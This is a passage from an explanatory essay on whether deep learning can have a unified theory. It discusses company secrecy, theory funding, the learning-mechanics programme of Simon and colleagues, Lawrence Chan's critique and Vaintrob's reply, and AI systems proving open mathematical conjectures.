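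Rapid changes in architecture explain why theories of particular designs go out of date, but they are a weaker explanation for the lack of general principles, because a unified theory should survive such changes. Backpropagation has been in use since the 1980s, and µP and scaling laws apply to both transformers and some older networks.

### Secrecy

Companies generally don't publish the training data or the full methods behind their most advanced models, which affects even simple comparisons. Hardt notes that researchers testing a language model don't know what was in its training data. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training data included more questions like those on the test.

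Even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to share what it learns. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about how much AI was accelerating research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the redacted material, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

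Secrecy removes two of the three practices that Donoho credits for the field's progress, sharing data and sharing code, and without them outsiders can't rerun an experiment. A company might discover a regularity in its largest training runs that theorists elsewhere couldn't test or explain. Companies may also understand their models better than their publications show, though there is no sign that any of them has a unified theory.

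But theorists don't need access to the largest models to make progress. The Pythia and Delphi language models are open, and nothing about the digit classifier is secret. Secrecy can explain why outsiders know so little about the newest models, but not why they still lack a theory of a network with 61,000 parameters.

### How much have funders spent?

Several large grants have gone specifically to the theory of deep learning. In 2020, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, gave two teams $10 million each, one led by the University of California, Berkeley and the other by Johns Hopkins University. Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020) announced $7.5 million from the US Office of Naval Research for a team from seven universities. In 2025, the Simons Foundation launched a collaboration on the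 physics of learning. It pays up to $2 million a year for collaborations of this type.

| Grant | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Simons, Berkeley team | 5 years from 2020 | $10 million | $2 million |
| NSF and Simons, Johns Hopkins team | 5 years from 2020 | $10 million | $2 million |
| Office of Naval Research | 5 years from 2020 | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Simons, physics of learning | 4 years from 2025 | up to $8 million | up to $2 million |

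The four grants total at most $35.5 million. Donoho estimates that companies spent billions on salaries for deep learning and billions more on computing. One billion dollars would pay for the four grants 28 times. The physics collaboration has 17 lead researchers, including LeCun, so it can spend at most about $118,000 a year on each researcher's work, including overheads.

The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. The table leaves out smaller grants, professors' salaries and theoretical research that companies fund internally, and most of the industrial money went into building products. Theorists also need much less computing power than the developers of large models.

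Developing a theory takes researchers, and companies can outbid universities for them. Greg Yang, who developed Tensor Programs, left Microsoft Research in 2023 to help found the AI company xAI. But Microsoft had paid for his work on Tensor Programs, so a theorist who goes into industry may still work on theory.

The grants went to leading theorists. According to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*, the Berkeley team included Peter Bartlett, Mikhail Belkin and Emmanuel Abbé, whose results on generalisation bounds, double descent and universality are among the best known in the field. The programme has closed, and no unified theory exists. But five years is a short time for such a goal, so this shows only that a few million dollars a year was not enough to reach it quickly.

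### Decades without a theory

Pessimists often argue that competent researchers have spent decades looking for a theory and would have found one if it existed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent and that the search itself has changed. The theory of neural networks was a branch of mathematics for most of its history, but theorists can now test an idea quickly on working systems. Some of the regularities they want to explain, such as the similarity between different models' internal representations, became visible only when models grew large. Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have also joined the field.

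The failure to find a theory so far is stronger evidence that none is possible if the search began earlier. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a theory is as likely to be possible as impossible, and that if it is possible, the chance of finding it each year is 1 in 40. If the search began in the 1940s, with the first mathematical models of neurons, 80 years without a theory should raise the probability that it is impossible from 50% to 88%. If it began with the 2012 ImageNet contest, only 14 years have passed, and the probability rises to 59%.

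Early theorists mostly asked which functions simple networks could represent, and by LeCun's account the field then neglected neural networks for over a decade, so counting those years as attempts at a theory of deep learning overstates the effort. But theorists have had longer than a 2012 start implies, because Breiman's questions date from 1995 and concern networks that people could already train.

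The same calculation shows that a record of failure cannot prove a theory impossible. If the chance of discovery were only 1 in 1,000 each year, there would be a 92% chance of still having no theory after 80 years, so the record would look almost the same as if the theory were impossible. People had been writing secret messages for many centuries before Claude Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical theory in the 1940s, and *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares the subject before then to alchemy.

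Even optimists such as Simon and colleagues admit that the mysteries are "arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago". Theorists can measure more in recent systems but also have more to explain, so extra effort may not bring a complete theory any closer.

### Telling neglect from difficulty

If neglect is the main problem, researchers should make rapid progress once they look closely at something. This has happened with the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues demonstrated the edge of stability through careful measurement on CIFAR-10, an ordinary dataset that had been available for more than ten years, so the discovery didn't require a large budget. Theorists had largely explained the effect within about four years.

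Theorists have proposed dozens of measures to predict generalisation since 2016, but none that Dziugaite and colleagues tested was reliable. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence fails to explain generalisation on certain constructed problems. More work on that approach would not help on those problems, but the proof doesn't rule out other approaches.

A better test would rule out secrecy, computing costs and changing architectures as explanations for failure. Funders could choose a few small networks and public datasets, keep them fixed for ten years, and reward theorists for predictions registered before the experiments. They would have to record the failed predictions too, and check whether the successful ones also held for networks and data that the theorists had not used to develop their theory. If the successes never extended beyond the original cases despite sustained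 work, that would be evidence of a structural difficulty. If they extended further each year, neglect would seem the better explanation for the lack of a theory.

AI could make it much cheaper to test whether more effort would produce a unified theory, by doing some of the theorists' work. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with it. If a great deal of capable AI labour still produced only separate theories of special cases, lack of effort would be a much less plausible explanation for the absence of a unified one.

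The ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve by about 2036 could serve as part of this record, but some are easier to score than others. It is unclear when "What would a theory capable of capturing natural data look like?" would count as answered. Their question about scaling laws is easier to score because they say the decisive test of any explanation is whether it predicts the exponents from first principles. Cagnetta and colleagues have already passed a limited version of that test.

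## Is a narrower theory already forming?

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues predicted a scientific theory of deep learning, by which they meant learning mechanics, a physics-like account of average training behaviour. They argued that parts of it already exist. Critics accept some of those parts but think they explain little about current models. Since then, AI systems have proved many open conjectures, so they may do much of the remaining work. In the published cases closest to learning theory, however, people still mostly chose what to prove.

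### The case for learning mechanics

Fourteen researchers signed the forecast, most of them soon after finishing their doctorates. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds Jamie Simon's research, Simon and Daniel Kunin recall working out its outline on whiteboards during a retreat. They sorted the field's successes into five groups, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Kind of result | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
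|---|---|---|
| Solvable models | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width | A gas with endlessly many molecules |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Boyle's law for gases |
| Theories of hyperparameters | µP | Rules for building scale models |
| Universal behaviour | Similar representations in different networks | Magnets and fluids that behave alike near a critical point |

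The argument is strongest when we consider the five groups together. A large network has billions of interacting parameters, and nobody designed it to follow simple laws. Yet its loss follows a power law, and its sharpness can settle near a value calculated from the learning rate. Such regularities would be surprising if every network needed its own theory. But a few regularities don't guarantee that a single theory connects them. Simon calls the current successes "pockets" of order and expects theorists to widen them until they join "in the next decade or so".

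One idea for joining them is the discretisation hypothesis, which treats a finite network as an approximation to an ideal infinite one, much as a weather forecast represents continuous air by values on a grid. The learning rate is the simplest example. If gradient descent on the one-parameter loss θ² starts at θ = 1 and takes infinitely small steps, θ shrinks to 0.135 by the time the learning rates of all the steps add up to 1. Ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1 give 0.107, and 100 steps with a rate of 0.01 give 0.133. If width and depth work in the same way, larger networks do better because they are closer to the infinite ideal.

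Simon has shown that this holds for models that only learn how to combine fixed random features. It remains a conjecture for networks that learn their own features. One reason to doubt it is that large steps steer training away from high curvature, which sometimes improves performance on new data, so the ideal limit may not be the best network in every respect.

### What the theory would have to do

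Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for a mature theory:

- **Fundamental:** it starts from the rules of training and eventually derives any assumptions it made along the way.
- **Mathematical:** it makes unambiguous statements about quantities.
- **Predictive:** simple, repeatable experiments confirm its claims.
- **Comprehensive:** it covers the training process, internal representations and final weights in a single picture, without describing every detail.
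- **Intuitive:** it makes deep learning easier to understand.
- **Useful:** it reduces tuning, guides the design of datasets and supports work on safety.
- **Humble:** it states where it stops working.

No existing result meets all seven requirements. The theory of deep linear networks is fundamental and mathematical, but engineers don't use such networks. Scaling laws are predictive and useful, but nobody can derive them for realistic models. µP comes closest, but it covers only how a few settings should change with a network's size. Comprehensiveness may be the hardest requirement, and meeting it would bring learning mechanics close to a unified theory of coarse quantities.

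Even a complete learning mechanics would leave much to other fields. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features and mechanisms inside trained networks. In this analogy, the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be psychology. In the interview, Simon says it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

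Modular addition shows how this division of labour can work. It works like a 12-hour clock, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. Interpretability researchers found that small networks trained on such sums represent numbers with waves, called Fourier features. Kunin, Simon and others then proved that these features emerge in a simplified model of training. The theorists were explaining a precise result that the interpretability researchers had already found. Kunin now wants to study other artificial tasks whose best features are known, and hopes the same model will also work on tasks whose best features are unknown.

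The programme's supporters express varying confidence about how soon its ten open problems will be solved. Simon and colleagues say in one place that they expect the problems can be solved within a decade, but elsewhere they promise only "major progress in the coming years". Some of the problems are matters of definition, such as what counts as a feature. Others concern why certain optimisers work better than others, or whether theorists can eliminate all hyperparameters. Simon says in the interview that the field won't have a simple end-to-end theory, like the old generalisation bounds, for a while.

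### Steam engines or organisms?

Like LeCun, Simon and colleagues point out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824. Carnot's work led to a limit on the efficiency of any engine that runs between a hot and a cold temperature, measured from absolute zero:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

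An engine with a boiler at 180°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most about 31% of its heat into work, whether it uses steam or air. An engineer can calculate this limit from the two temperatures alone and ignore the pistons, valves and individual molecules. A similar theory of deep learning would need a short list of quantities that determine, say, a network's test error. Theorists have candidates for parts of such a list, but no list that works for networks in general.

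The comparison makes an eventual theory plausible, but it does little to support a ten-year deadline. More than a century passed between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's theory. Robert Boyle described how a gas's pressure depends on its volume in 1662, nearly 200 years before James Clerk Maxwell worked out how the speeds of its molecules are distributed. Deep learning theorists should be faster, since they already know the rules of their system and can run an experiment in minutes. But the early gas experimenters studied a simpler material, because a jar of nitrogen has nothing like the structure of English text.

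A reader of *Quick paper review* suggested a different comparison by asking, "Will there be a theory of biology?" Biologists have made great progress without equations from which they could derive an organism, but they do have successful mathematical theories of narrower subjects. For example, if 10% of the copies of a gene in a population are one variant, and mating is random with respect to that gene, about 1% of individuals will inherit two copies of the variant. This calculation works for many genes and species, but you can't learn from it what the gene does.

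Simon and colleagues also hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, by explaining how the mechanisms inside networks come to exist. Natural selection unifies biology in this sense, but biologists still have to examine an animal to find out how its eye works. The nerve fibres in a human retina lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, while those in an octopus's eye lie behind them. Both eyes work well, and the difference comes from their evolutionary histories.

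Whether physics or biology is the better comparison therefore depends partly on how much accidents of training shape a network's mechanisms. If networks with different random starting weights develop the same mechanisms, physics is the better comparison. Current evidence is mixed, since their mechanisms are more alike in broad category than in detail. If biology is the better comparison, researchers could understand networks very well without ever having a unified theory as defined here.

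### Lawrence Chan's criticism

In *Quick paper review*, Lawrence Chan found the case for some theory stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. Chan mainly objected that research in learning mechanics had mostly explained known phenomena after the fact. µP was the exception, but engineers had told Chan that the academic theories were not useful for language models in practice. Simon is more favourable in the interview, saying that developers used µP a great deal around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling. Because companies keep their training methods secret, outsiders can't easily check how much µP contributed.

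Chan also argued that much simpler mathematics had achieved more. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others, which researchers call superposition. Small models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, a method of separating the features, and Chan reports that at least one leading AI company uses versions of them in production. This is a good argument against judging theories by their difficulty, but a weaker one against the programme of Simon and colleagues, because they also recommend simple models and frequent experiments.

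The objection about ambition is harder to answer. Learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so auditors couldn't use it alone to check a model for hidden dangers. Simon and colleagues would leave that work to interpretability.

A few days later, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Conversations with other researchers, including Dmitry Vaintrob, had led Chan to revisit the literature on infinitely wide networks. Chan had associated this work mainly with the neural tangent kernel, whose features stay frozen, and had credited µP to Greg Yang's individual genius. Chan had overlooked the earlier research on random networks that Yang built on, partly because its name, mean-field theory, was also used for a different line of work. Finding it persuaded Chan that µP came from a research tradition whose predictions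 experiments had confirmed.

Chan's change of mind was limited. Chan still considered it "far from established" that a theory would explain why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features they learn. Chan also did not think µP had much to do with safety. Chan's advice to mathematically minded newcomers changed most, and would now start with mean-field theory and Tensor Programs.

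### Physics before it could explain the sun

In a comment on Chan's earlier essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Vaintrob argued that critics expect too much of an unfinished science. Vaintrob imagines people before the Second World War fearing that the sun would destroy the Earth. Physicists then had rough rules for how hot bodies glow, experiments that contradicted those rules, an almost exact account of the hydrogen atom, several limiting cases that each worked in some conditions, and crude instruments. None of these was enough to explain the sun, but physicists kept improving all of them and eventually explained it. Vaintrob thinks theories of what happens inside networks are at a similar stage, and that it would be a mistake to give up because no tool yet explains a language model.

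Chan replied that physicists already knew a great deal about the sun by the 1930s. Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out the composition of stellar atmospheres in 1925. Arthur Eddington had argued in the 1920s that the sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, which converts about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Astronomers also knew how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars were related, and what some stars become when they die. In Chan's view, scaling laws resemble the relations between brightness and mass, and infinite-width limits may roughly correspond to theories of dead stars. But deep learning theorists have nothing comparable to the discovery of what the sun is made of or what powers it.

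Chan found a closer parallel in the nineteenth century, when Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old. Biologists and geologists had evidence that it was far older. Kelvin didn't know about nuclear energy, so more work with the physics of the time could not have given him the right answer. Classical learning theory may be in the same position after the random-label experiment. Chan wants much more spending on theory, but thinks that anyone who proposes to explain large parts of deep learning should be able to name a new idea that the old theory lacked, or show striking experimental results.

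Vaintrob's candidate is a mean-field theory in which the features can change. Vaintrob says that unpublished work with Kaarel Hänni uses it to explain how a Bayesian learner can learn, from a manageable number of examples, any mechanism that fits into a small circuit. Vaintrob also says that the theory reproduces how networks learn modular addition, which the neural tangent kernel does not. Applying it to networks trained by gradient descent would be a much stronger test.

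### Will AI supply the theory?

AI's mathematical ability has advanced quickly since Simon and colleagues predicted that it would assist human theorists rather than replace them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results that an internal model had produced with, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most were general proofs.

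AI has also helped to prove results in learning theory and neighbouring subjects, including one that bears on Breiman's question about poor local minima. Some losses would have no bad local minima if the training data were unlimited, and theorists want to know whether this remains true with a finite training set. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) shows that it can fail for certain losses with sharp corners. The researchers had suspected this since 2021 but couldn't prove it. In August 2026, they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to test the idea numerically, and the experiments convinced them. The model then proposed where to look for the bad minima. Its first argument was too weak, because the guaranteed probability of finding one fell to zero as the training set grew. The researchers then used separate copies of the model to write proofs and to check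 them.

*Peppy* (Suh, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-assisted method for proving exactly how fast gradient-based algorithms converge. The method settled several open problems, including conjectures about a classic accelerated form of gradient descent. In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), GPT-5.6 helped to prove results about learners that simply minimise their training error. The researchers supplied the main definitions and questions, and corrected serious flaws in several of GPT-5.6's suggestions.

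### The missing statement

A prover needs a statement to prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the central question about the Riemann zeta function, but deep learning theorists still disagree about what a feature is, which measure of simplicity networks favour and which statistics of the data matter. Solving a famous problem in learning theory may not help resolve any of these disagreements.

A November 2026 result on sample compression illustrates this. A sample compression scheme keeps a few training examples from which one can reconstruct a rule that labels all the others correctly. For the rule "answer yes if x is at most a", the scheme need only keep the largest number labelled "yes". If one example out of 50,000 suffices, the reconstructed rule has an error rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. For decades, theorists had tried to work out how many examples such a scheme needs for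 a class with VC dimension d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Warmuth et al., 2026) proves that about d² are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier bound grew exponentially with d.

This is a large advance in classical theory, but it explains nothing about the network with 1.6 million parameters that learned from 50,000 photographs. If d is about 1.6 million, d² is over two trillion. Even a size proportional to d, the best that theorists hope for, would be larger than the training set. The random-label argument also applies to any limit that depends only on d.

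Finding a useful intermediate statement can be a large part of the work. The most informative Boolean function conjecture concerns a string of random bits and a noisy copy of it. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, the conjecture is that no yes-or-no fact about the original reveals more than 0.53 bits about the copy. Recording one of the original bits reaches this limit. According to *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong found a function that reduced the conjecture to an optimisation problem in 14 variables. AI then led the work of dividing that problem into regions and solving it.

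AI can also propose statements. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes an agent that trains small models on mathematical examples, examines how they work and turns what it finds into a precise conjecture. It then looks for counterexamples and can attempt a proof. In a controlled test, the agent's rules generalised better when it had evidence from altering parts of the small models. Researchers could try the same approach on networks themselves, where experiments are easy to run, but they would have to guard against formulas that fit by chance. If an AI system tries 10,000 formulas and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the existing experiments by accident, about ten will fit, and researchers would need new experiments to find out whether any of them is a law.

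Another problem is that a badly stated conjecture can be refuted on a technicality. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on 200 randomly chosen conjectures and found that some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture's author had forgotten to state a condition. Suppose someone conjectures that wider networks never generalise worse. An AI system might refute this with an absurd learning rate, like the one in Abbe and Sandon's universal network, and the refutation would reveal nothing about ordinary training. But some questions about deep learning are already precise enough to be worth attempting. *VALG* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for research in machine learning theory, cites the open problem of whether deep learning's advantage over linear models always depends on the distribution of the data.

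### Could people follow the result?

An AI-written theory might be easy or hard to understand. In *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1*, Park and Talagrand (2026) explain a proof of one of Talagrand's own conjectures that GPT-6 Astra produced entirely by itself, and they call it "very beautiful". Leech and colleagues describe a result that is much harder to absorb, a 199-page paper in the October release on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its main theorem takes only nine lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so mathematicians can know exactly what the model has proved long before they understand why it is true. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand such results.

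Deep learning theory could develop the same split between knowing and understanding. An AI system might find a formula that predicts the test error of any ordinary network, and researchers could confirm it by training new ones. If the formula filled a thousand pages, engineers could still use it to design networks, but it would predict without explaining, like the neural network that already forecasts losses better than the standard scaling law. Safety is part of the reason Simon and colleagues want a theory that people can read, because people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust those systems to police themselves.
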